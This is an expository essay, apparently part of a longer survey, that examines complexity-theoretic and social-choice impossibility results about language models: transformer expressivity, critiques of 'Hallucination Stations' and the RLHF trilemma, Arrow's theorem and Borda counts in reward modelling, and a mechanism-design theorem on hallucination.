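TC⁰ includes tasks such as adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but probably not following a ball under five cups while somebody swaps the cups in pairs. This task is among the hardest in the class NC¹, and if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no single transformer can do it in one pass for every number of swaps. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. Constant depth is enough for four cups.

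The theorem concerns a fixed transformer and lists that grow without limit, so it doesn't predict failure at any particular length. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. A model with dozens of layers could therefore, in principle, follow the ball through any list that fits in its prompt, but this doesn't show that training would lead a model to this method.

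### Written steps and tools

Language models can normally use more than one pass to answer. They make one pass for each token they output, and each pass can use the tokens already written. A model that writes down where the ball is after each swap has only an easy step to do each time. The chain of dependent calculations grows with the length of the output, so the one-pass theorem no longer covers the system.

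Two theorems from 2024, both cited in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), describe how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that it adds little if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the prompt. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, under mild assumptions about the architecture. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes $T$ steps can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates. Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

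The extra tokens don't have to be readable reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment, by researchers including Merrill, in which strings of dots worked in place of a written chain of thought. But dots can't replace written steps on every task, because they give the model more positions to calculate with in parallel without carrying a result from one step to the next. A model that writes only dots while following the cups still has to find the ball within a fixed number of layers.

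Calling a tool can save a model most of the steps. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the example of a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. A model may need thousands of tokens to work through it in text, but a single call to a dedicated tool gives the same result. However, somebody has to manage the tools and check that they work.

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) classifies agents in more detail by matching each type with a type of abstract machine. It then compares how long each type of agent takes to evaluate a network of calculations in which some use the results of others. If each response has a fixed maximum length, some types can't evaluate the network at all. A theorem about "language models" therefore has to specify whether the system may write, store and reread text, and whether it may run programs.

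### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that agents can't overcome the limits of a single pass. They start from the number of operations attention requires, which grows as $N^2 d$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens, where $d$ is the number of values that represent each token. A model performs a fixed number of operations for a prompt of a given length, whatever the task. On their system, Llama-3.2-3B always used 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt.

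They infer that a model can't correctly carry out a task that takes more than about $N^2 d$ steps. Their theorem is that if a prompt of length $N$ contains a task of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher, with $n < N$, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof cites Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less. A corollary extends the claim to checking another agent's work.

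A model that writes more makes more passes, and its total computation has no fixed limit unless somebody sets one. The main mistake is to treat the limit on computation in one pass as the limit for the whole answer. In yonkeltron's forum thread on *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares this to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a constant amount of work per clock cycle. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same point formally in their result on written steps.

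The argument also fails on its own examples:

- *Multiplying matrices.* The schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. But two 100-by-100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so a prompt that contains them has $N \ge 20{,}000$, and $N^2$ is at least 400 million. The task needs only 1 million multiplications, which is well within the supposed budget.
- *Counting strings.* Sikka and Sikka include the question of how many strings of length $k$ a set of $n$ tokens allows. Listing the strings may take exponential time, but their number is simply $n^k$.
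- *Finding the shortest route.* To check that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they would compare about $10^{17}$ routes. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs about 400 million steps.

The time-hierarchy theorem can't close these gaps, because it proves that some problems need more time but doesn't show that any of these problems do. The formula $N^2 d$ is also a poor estimate for short prompts. For the 17-token prompt, it gives fewer than 900,000 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the measured number. The formula leaves out multiplication by the model's weights, which accounts for nearly all the computation.

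Sikka and Sikka's corollary assumes that checking a solution takes as long as finding it. As hwayne objects, a problem may take exponential time to solve even though its solutions are quick to check. Matrix multiplication is another counterexample. Rusins Freivalds showed in the 1970s that we can test whether $AB = C$ by choosing a random vector $x$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. A wrong product passes each test with probability at most one half, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. However, no known method can always check quickly that a route is the shortest, so some checking probably is hard.

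Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 overcome the limit. Their first reason, that each step still has the same complexity, repeats the mistake about single passes. Their second and better reason is that the number of tokens a model may write is far too small for many tasks. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on larger puzzles. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, more than a model can normally write out.

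But a model can write a program of a few lines that prints all the moves. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argues that the experimental set-up confounds the study's conclusion, and reinterprets the collapse as an "agentic gap". An agent that can run code is limited by the computer's time and storage as well as by its own output.

Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and they mention systems that combine models with other programs. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that includes agents. A correct version would be that an agent and its tools can't solve every instance of a problem that needs more than $t$ steps if they perform at most $t$ steps in total. The same limit applies to every computer and every person. An agent that reaches this limit doesn't have to hallucinate, because it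 can report that it ran out of time.

Agents in 2026 use tools in this way. A coding agent reads files, writes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, reports that systems with tools outperform o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, at about a third of the cost per task. Those two models date from 2025, so the comparison is stronger evidence that tools help than it is of the current limits of reasoning models.

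Long tasks are still difficult because errors accumulate, a problem unrelated to complexity classes. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. If tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and the agent repairs those, the figure rises to 90%. The length of task an agent can complete therefore depends heavily on its error rate and on how well it can check its work, both of which can improve.

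### Learning from human behaviour

The disputed proof that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable also uses complexity theory. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues conclude from it that any AI systems created in the short run are at best decoys, and that mistaking them for models of the mind distorts our picture of ourselves.

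The objection by Guerzhoy, that the proof covers arbitrary sources of examples, comes down to the quantifiers. For every fast learner $A$, the proof provides some distribution $D$ on which it fails, but the conclusion needs failure on the distribution of human behaviour:

$$\forall A\;\exists D:\ A \text{ fails on } D \qquad \text{is weaker than} \qquad \forall A:\ A \text{ fails on } D_{\text{human}}$$

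A problem that is hard in general can be easy for the inputs that occur in practice. Suppose we want to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total. No known method is fast for every list. But the problem is easy for the list 1, 2, 4, 9, 20, 45, because each number is larger than all the earlier ones together. To reach 56, we take the largest number that fits, 45, which leaves 11. Then we take 9 and 2. On such lists, this method always finds a solution if there is one, because if we skipped a number that fits, the smaller numbers together couldn't make up for it. Longer lists of this kind are hardly any harder.

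Learning problems can be easy for similar reasons. A learner needs few examples if a text's label depends on whether the text contains a certain word, but if the label depends on a secret cipher, then under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast learner can predict it much better than chance. A person with a computer could label texts with such a cipher, so human behaviour can be partly unlearnable. But other people couldn't predict those labels either, so failing to predict them doesn't show that a system lacks human-like intelligence.

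To repair the proof, someone would have to show that hard cases are a substantial part of ordinary human behaviour and that a system must handle them to count as human-like. Guerzhoy sees fundamental barriers to such proofs. One difficulty is that complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input, while human behaviour is a single source with no obvious size to increase. Whether a machine can learn enough of it is therefore mainly an empirical question.

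### Impossibility results as design specifications

Guo proposes using impossibility results as specifications for engineers. The thesis contains sixteen specifications, each consisting of a computable boundary, the consequence of crossing it and a rule for designing the system. One requires systems that search for documents and then answer from them to have at least as many independent measures of quality as stages. If the only score for a two-stage system is the share of correct final answers, a score of 60% could come from bad searches or from bad use of good documents, and these need different repairs.

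In the thesis, Guo claims that a transformer's accuracy falls faster than exponentially past a critical number of reasoning steps. According to Guo, the model's width and number of layers determine this limit, and no amount of training can move it. Across twelve transformers, Guo puts the limit at between 19 and 31 steps. Training the models further on solutions of optimal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. The design rule is to hand longer calculations to a tool.

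This is sensible advice, but the claimed ceiling needs assumptions beyond the model's size. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that some transformers of fixed size can carry out a polynomial number of steps without error if they write down the intermediate results. So layers and width alone don't set a ceiling for every model that reasons in writing. A ceiling might still exist for steps a model must perform internally, or for models that make errors in a particular way.

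Systems with tools do better on SWE-bench Pro, which Guo also attributes to the horizon. But tools would help with software even without a horizon, because running a test reveals mistakes that a model might otherwise miss.

The memory bound fits Guo's scheme better, because anyone can calculate it from the size of the state. A random ten-digit number carries about 33.2 bits, so a fixed state of 65,536 bits can hold at most about 1,970 of them. An engineer whose system has to recall 3,000 should choose a larger state or let the model look the numbers up in a file. The bound doesn't rule out storing 1,900 numbers in the smaller state, but a trained model may still fail to recall them. The fixed-state models in the long-context experiments failed after at most nine pairs, so the engineer would also have to measure how much the model recalls.

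## Theorems about aggregating preferences, applied to training and to model parts

Developers usually train a language model further on people's judgments of its responses. People disagree about which responses are better, so this training has to combine their judgments into a single standard. Social choice theory studies how to combine preferences, mostly with elections in mind, and its impossibility theorems bear quite directly on this training. Mechanism design, a neighbouring field, studies how to get honest information from people who have a stake in the outcome. More surprisingly, one of its theorems can be applied to the parts of a single model.

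### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Position* describes in three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate responses that people have written.
2. Annotators compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical score.
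3. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model that step 1 produced.

The usual reward model assumes that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$\sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. This formula, the Bradley-Terry model, treats disagreement as random noise around one shared standard. If the annotators actually want different things, training fits the same formula anyway, and the scores become a compromise between them.

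### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn several voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, in which ties are allowed. It has four conditions:

- *Any rankings.* The rule produces a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Unanimity.* If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence.* The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and not on where they put C.
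- *No dictator.* There is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the first, as three voters are enough to show:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking.

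The same voters give a short proof of a slightly weaker theorem, in which the rule has to treat all voters alike and all options alike instead of merely having no dictator:

1. In the table, the voters split two to one on every pair. By independence and equal treatment, the rule must either side with the majority on all three pairs, side with the minority on all three, or declare three ties.
2. Siding with the majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which isn't a ranking. Siding with the minority gives the reverse cycle. The rule therefore has to declare a tie whenever the voters split two to one.
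3. Now suppose that two voters rank the options A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B. By step 2, A ties with C and B ties with C, so A ties with B. But all three voters prefer A to B, so this violates unanimity.

### Arrow's conditions in RLHF

Arrow's theorem is about rules that take a complete ranking from every voter. RLHF doesn't strictly fit, because each annotator sees only a few pairs of responses and may choose differently on another day. But the theorem applies to an idealised version of RLHF in which each annotator has a fixed ranking of the responses to a prompt and compares every pair, and the reward model can give each response any score. The reward model then turns individual rankings into a collective one, so it has to break at least one of Arrow's conditions.

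The first condition holds because scores are numbers and always produce a ranking. There is also no dictator if there are many annotators, although a developer whose written guidelines settled every comparison would come close to being one. Unanimity also holds in this idealised setting. Independence is the condition that fails, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example showing how.

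Five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If every person compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model gives red the highest score. Yet three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green. The fitted scores imply that about 58% of the group prefers red to blue, although the true share is 40%.

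Without the comparisons involving green, blue would have scored higher than red. Including them puts red above blue, even though nobody ranks green first and nobody changed their mind about red and blue. In RLHF, a developer's choice of which responses to show annotators can therefore determine which of two other responses scores higher.

Unanimity can fail too if annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose two annotators rank four responses W, X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Z, W, X, Y. If they compare only W with Z, Y with Z, and X with Y, then W and Y each beat Z two times out of three and so get equal scores. X always beats Y, so X scores higher than W, even though all three annotators prefer W to X.

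Arrow's theorem shows that a developer who wants a rule for aggregating preferences to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives has to give up another of the theorem's conditions. It doesn't make RLHF impossible, because RLHF doesn't require reward models to satisfy independence.

### The link to the Borda count

The colour example counts wins using a voting rule called the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward learning with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by this count. Their theorem concerns hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Like the model with two scholarship users, the reward model receives the same input, here a pair of responses, from people who want different things.

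With equally frequent comparisons, the proof is short. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer improves the predictions, which gives for every response $a$

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}$$

The right side is the Borda count of $a$, up to a constant factor, and the left side is the number of wins the scores predict. If we add ½ to both sides, for a comparison of $a$ with itself, the left side becomes a strictly increasing function of $r_a$. Responses with higher scores therefore have higher Borda counts.

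*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, concludes that RLHF should therefore be expected sometimes to overrule majorities, smooth away rare but important preferences, and reward strategic labelling. The colour example also illustrates strategic labelling. If the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, red wins only 4 comparisons, green wins 5 and blue wins 6, so blue comes first. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, every deterministic voting rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards this kind of lie.

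These are consequences of the theory, and how often they occur depends on how much annotators disagree. If nearly everyone ranks the responses in the same order, the Borda count agrees with the majority, and the scores cause no problems.

### How common are majority cycles?

No set of scores can represent a cycle, because $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$ is impossible. If the three voters in the table were annotators, each option would win half of its comparisons, so all the scores would be equal. The reward model would predict an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one.

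Whether such cycles are common depends on what we assume about people. Suppose three annotators each rank the responses completely at random. For any three responses, there are $6^3 = 216$ combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, which is one in 18. With 300 responses, we can form 100 separate groups of three, and the probability that none of these groups contains a cycle is

$$\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{100} \approx 0.3\%$$

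At least one cycle is therefore almost certain. In 2025, Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved a more general result and concluded that methods that rely on a reward model cannot fully capture human preferences.

This is correct, but "fully" is a strong requirement. Treating rankings as random also implies that annotators have nothing in common, whereas hardly anyone prefers gibberish to a clear answer. If responses differ only in length, and each annotator likes a response less the further it is from their favourite length, majority preferences among an odd number of annotators never form a cycle. A cycle among three bad responses does no harm if a majority prefers some fourth response to each of them. The theorem doesn't establish how often cycles occur among the best responses, which is what matters in practice.

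*Jackpot!* recommends a rule called maximal lotteries, which handles cycles by randomising. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the responses that no single response beats by majority vote on average. In the three-voter cycle, it gives each option a probability of one third. In the colour example, it always picks blue. Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because a lottery isn't a ranking. Language models already sample their output, so they could carry out such a lottery without an added mechanism.

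### What averaging loses

Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose response A is worth 0.5 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, while response B is worth 0.4 to that same 60% and 1 to the rest. The average value is 0.3 for A and 0.64 for B. But if everyone reliably chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

Noise in people's choices can help here because it reveals how strong their preferences are. People with only a slight preference often choose the response they like less, while people with a strong preference choose more consistently. If the 60% who prefer A choose it only 55% of the time, and the 40% who prefer B choose it 88% of the time, B wins about 62% of the comparisons.

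In 2025, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang measured this loss as the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that a training method achieves. They assumed that every person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a multiplier $\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. In the worst case, the ratio for RLHF is about $\beta$, and the penalty for moving away from the original model can make it much larger. No method that learns from such choices can guarantee a ratio below about $\beta/2$. This theorem is more informative about RLHF than Arrow's because its assumptions include the noise in people's choices and the strength of their preferences. Like most worst-case results, though, it doesn't show how much real annotators lose.

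Asking for numerical ratings would avoid the problem in principle. A model fitted to ratings by least squares estimates the average rating, which would put B ahead in the example. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover this method, because it applies only to rules that take rankings as input. But averaging ratings requires a common scale, and one person may give 0.4 for the same strength of preference that another rates 0.9.

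### The RLHF trilemma

In *Position*, Subramanyam Sahoo and three colleagues propose a limit of another kind. They call it the Alignment Trilemma, like the unrelated checklist by Ulurmak and Kurban, and claim that no RLHF system can have three properties together:

- *Representativeness.* A policy, meaning a trained model's way of responding, has some value $V_h(\pi)$ for each person $h$. A policy $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-representative if the estimate from the reward model differs from the population's average value by at most $\varepsilon$.
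- *Tractability.* The number of samples and the amount of computing grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem and with the required accuracy.
- *Robustness.* For a randomly drawn disturbance, such as an unusual input or some poisoned training data, the policy's average value stays above a minimum $V_{\min}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The paper by Sahoo and colleagues does not contain the proof its abstract claims, that an $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 and a $\delta$ below 0.001 together require exponentially many operations. It states the trilemma informally, discusses each pair of properties in turn and asserts bounds. The limitations section calls these arguments "complexity sketches". We therefore have to test the claim against the definitions.

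Representativeness, as defined, is the accuracy of an opinion poll. If values lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of random respondents for one fixed policy and 95% confidence:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 18,500 people. The formula doesn't depend on population size, so the same number is enough for a town or the whole world. Sahoo and colleagues ask for 10 to 100 million samples for "true global representation" but don't derive that figure.

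But training chooses among many policies, and the one that does best in a poll may owe its lead to luck. To prevent this, the estimates have to be accurate for all the candidate policies at once. With $M$ candidates, the 2 in the logarithm becomes $2M$. If each respondent rates every candidate, a million candidates require about 87,500 respondents, fewer than five times as many as one candidate requires.

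For a neural network, $M$ is vastly larger. A billion 16-bit weights allow so many policies that the formula gives about 55 trillion respondents. That number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary, because many settings of the weights behave almost identically. The number grows only in proportion to the number of weights, so the method still counts as tractable under the definition. Annotators in RLHF also compare two responses at a time, which gives much less information than rating a whole policy would. These are serious problems, but they come from the model and the type of data, not from the number of people in the world.

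### Robustness and the exponential bound

Robustness is defined as a probability, but Sahoo and colleagues describe it as performance under "worst-case perturbations". The difference greatly affects how much checking is needed. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, whereas we can check the probability for a finished policy by trying disturbances at random. If about 3,000 in a row cause no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001, however many possible disturbances there are.

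Sahoo and colleagues argue that representativeness and robustness are intractable together, but their argument uses a worst-case problem that differs from the one in their definition. They seek the policy with the highest value under the most harmful disturbance. They say, perhaps correctly, that finding this disturbance is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast for every instance.

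Their main bound is

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\kappa\, 2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta}\right)$$

operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the context, $n$ is the size of the population and $\kappa$ is a factor that they don't define. Since $n$ is in the denominator, larger populations make the bound weaker. With $d = 50$, $\kappa = 1$ and the two tolerances from the abstract, it is about $10^{16}$ operations for a million people but only about $10^{12}$ for eight billion. This contradicts the paper's own argument that global populations are the hard case, and also a separate bound in the paper, which grows in proportion to the population. Even $10^{16}$ operations would be no obstacle, because training a large language model takes more than $10^{24}$.

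The factor $2^d$ is the number of contexts if each dimension is a yes-or-no feature. Learning people's values separately in every context would take time exponential in $d$, but this is only necessary if their values in one context reveal nothing about their values in similar ones. As in the argument about learning human behaviour, the hard case is learning an arbitrary function, and people's values are probably much more regular than that.

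The definitions also allow a trivial solution. A model that gives the same polite refusal to every prompt is easy to build, and a poll can measure its value accurately. It is also robust if $V_{\min}$ is below that value and people's opinion of refusals doesn't change. To rule this out, the trilemma would need a minimum value that such a model can't reach.

A similar impossibility does hold. Suppose 5% of the ratings come from saboteurs whom nobody can identify, and every rating is 0 or 1. If half of the honest people approve of a policy and all the saboteurs give it a 1, the share of approving ratings is 52.5%. If about 55.3% of the honest people approve and all the saboteurs give it a 0, the share is also 52.5%. The data look the same in both cases, so any estimate of honest approval is wrong by at least about 2.6 percentage points in one of them. No amount of ratings or computing can therefore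 guarantee an accuracy of 0.01. Sahoo and colleagues claim that corrupting 5% of annotations makes robustness collapse, but here it can shift an average by only about 5 percentage points.

### Narrow annotator pools

Sahoo and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise how developers choose annotators. They describe pools of about a thousand people, mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Developers select people who tend to agree with one another, because agreement makes the data less noisy.

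The poll formula assumes that respondents are chosen at random, and adding more respondents doesn't correct a biased selection. Suppose a policy's average value is 0.8 for the fifth of the population that resembles the annotators and 0.4 for everyone else. The population's average is 0.48, but a pool drawn only from the first group gives an estimate near 0.8, whether it has a thousand members or a million. Sahoo and colleagues put the actual error at more than 0.3 to 0.5 across cultures, but they report no measurements, so we don't know how large it is. Recruiting a broader sample or giving more weight to underrepresented groups can correct the bias, and neither requires exponential computation.

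An accurate average doesn't protect minorities, despite the name "representativeness". If a policy has a value of 1 for 90% of people and 0 for the other 10%, a perfect estimate of its average value is 0.9, and the policy counts as fully representative. Someone who cares about minorities has to measure each group separately. To estimate the average in each of 200 countries to within 0.01, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together, the poll formula gives about 9 million respondents. This is close to the lower end of the paper's range, so the paper's figure may reflect a demand for accuracy in every group. The number of respondents needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

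Measuring groups separately is useful only if training uses the results. According to *Position*, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, models several groups of users and optimises for the group that fares worst. If a user's group is known, a system can also respond differently to different users, so no single collective ranking is needed.

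### Honest reports and balanced payments

Annotators are like voters in that they have opinions and can misreport them. Michal Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025, since revised) applies a theorem about honest reporting to the parts of a model, which are much less like voters. It models how an answer is produced as an "auction of ideas" in which the bidders are components such as attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text.

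An example with two neighbours explains the original theorem. Planting a tree between their houses would be worth 30 euros to Ann and would cost Bob 20 euros' worth of sunlight. Planting is the better choice overall, but if the neighbours only have to state their figures, both have a reason to exaggerate. A payment rule can ensure that neither gains by lying, by charging each person for the loss their report causes others. Ann pays 20 euros because her report decides the matter against Bob, and Bob pays nothing.

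But someone has to receive the 20 euros. If Bob does, he can claim a loss of 29 euros and collect 29. In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if people may have any valuations, every rule that makes honesty the best strategy and always picks the best outcome must use payments of this general type. Such payments cannot always add up to zero.

In Karpowicz's version, component $i$ has private knowledge $\theta_i$ and receives the utility $v_i - p_i$, where $v_i$ is the value of the answer given its knowledge and $p_i$ is its payment. The theorem concerns four properties:

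- *Truthfulness.* Reporting its knowledge accurately is each component's best strategy, whatever the others report.
- *Semantic information conservation.* The payments always add up to zero. Karpowicz interprets this as a ban on creating confidence that the components' knowledge doesn't support.
- *Relevant-source participation.* Every component with relevant knowledge has a utility of at least zero.
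- *Knowledge-constrained optimality.* Among the answers that stay within the available knowledge, the system gives the one with the highest total value, after subtracting a penalty for errors and omissions.

### When the theorem applies

Under the theorem, the four properties conflict if the components' possible valuations vary continuously, in a sense the paper defines, and the relevant knowledge is contested. In the main example, knowledge is contested when all the components hold some relevant fact in common.

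We can see why with two components, each of which either reveals what it knows or withholds it. In the simplest case, where the penalty is constant, payments that add up to zero require

$$h_1(\theta_2) + h_2(\theta_1) = G(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

where $G$ is the value of the best answer and each $h_i$ is a part of component $i$'s payment that doesn't depend on its own report. The table gives $G$ when each fact is worth 1. The last column adds the values for "both" and "neither" and subtracts the other two.

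| Knowledge | Neither reveals | Only 1 reveals | Only 2 reveals | Both reveal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the same fact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each holds a different fact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For any sum of the form $h_1(\theta_2) + h_2(\theta_1)$, the interaction is zero because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. When both components hold the same fact, no choice of $h_1$ and $h_2$ can balance the payments. With three components, a fact that only two of them share isn't enough to prevent balance, because the relevant interaction involves all three at once.

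Karpowicz lists further limits. The proof doesn't use participation, so the other three properties conflict even without it. The conflict also depends on the strictest standard of honesty. If honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, given shared beliefs about what information the others have, constructions from the 1970s balance the payments exactly. Under the paper's valuations, the conflict also disappears if one of the available answers expresses all the relevant truth. A question about a capital city has such an answer, so even if every component has that information, the theorem doesn't imply that the model must get it wrong.

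The paper defines hallucination as excess confidence, meaning that the combined answer is more certain than the components justify. Even a correct answer can be a hallucination in this sense, which is far from the everyday meaning of the word. The paper states that its theorem doesn't prove that a model's output must be false.

The introductory example doesn't show a forced failure either. Someone asks about the outcome of negotiations between two countries, and the model's knowledge includes the fact that they discussed a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. The model could reply with exactly that. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it less satisfying than an invented outcome. But the optimality property requires the best answer within the available knowledge, so an invented outcome shouldn't count as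 better.

### Two results about combined probabilities

Karpowicz proves two more theorems that don't assume independent private knowledge. One covers systems that average the probability forecasts of their components. Suppose one component gives the word that comes next a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.1. Their average logarithmic loss is about 1.20, but the averaged forecast of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. Karpowicz counts the difference as confidence that the components didn't supply.

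The calculation is correct whenever the components disagree about that word. But the same difference is a standard reason to average forecasts, because it means the average does better than its members typically do. It would be odd to call this a failure, and it occurs just as much when people average several meteorologists' forecasts.

The other theorem covers transformers, which add up contributions from their components before converting the total into probabilities. If we convert each contribution into probabilities separately, the components' losses always add up to more than the loss of the final output. In a toy transformer that correctly predicts "fox" after "The quick brown", they add up to 5.563 more. Only 0.295 of this comes from disagreement between the components, and the rest would remain if they all agreed.

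Dividing the same network into different components changes the number without changing any output. Karpowicz therefore treats it as a diagnostic of the chosen accounting, not as a test of whether an answer is true or supported. The number is always positive, even for correct answers, so it can't explain why some answers are false.

### Do model parts have interests?

The theorem about honest reporting assumes participants who could report something else and might gain from it. Bob, for example, can claim a loss of 29 euros, and he wants the money. An attention head computes a fixed function of its input once training has ended, so it can't choose a different report. It also doesn't receive payments in any ordinary sense. Karpowicz suggests that payments could correspond to training penalties or to a component's share of attention, but calls the link to attention a proposal, not an established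 identity.

Standard training adjusts all the weights to reduce one loss for the whole network, so the natural analogy is a team whose members share a single goal. The conflict disappears for such a team. If every component's utility is the total value of the answer, reporting accurately is the best strategy without any payments, so every payment can be zero and the payments sum to zero as well. The conflict in the theorem comes from assuming that each component values the answer only according to its own knowledge. The paper doesn't derive this assumption from how training works, though training might still produce components that behave as if they had interests.

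The mathematics may be right, but nobody has shown that the theorem applies to an ordinary language model. Karpowicz leaves empirical tests to future work and says that readers have to check whether the conditions hold for the model and question at hand. One of his practical suggestions, which doesn't depend on the auction, is to check answers against a body of trusted evidence. A program can sometimes tell whether an answer goes beyond what the evidence implies, but an answer that passes may still be false if the evidence is wrong.

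The theorem would fit better if the bidders were separate agents with different owners. Suppose a travel assistant combines reports from several hotels' agents into one recommendation, and charges or pays each hotel according to how its report changes the result. The hotels want different recommendations, their agents can exaggerate, and the payments are real money. The assistant's operator could face the same problem as the neighbours with the tree, however good the language models are.
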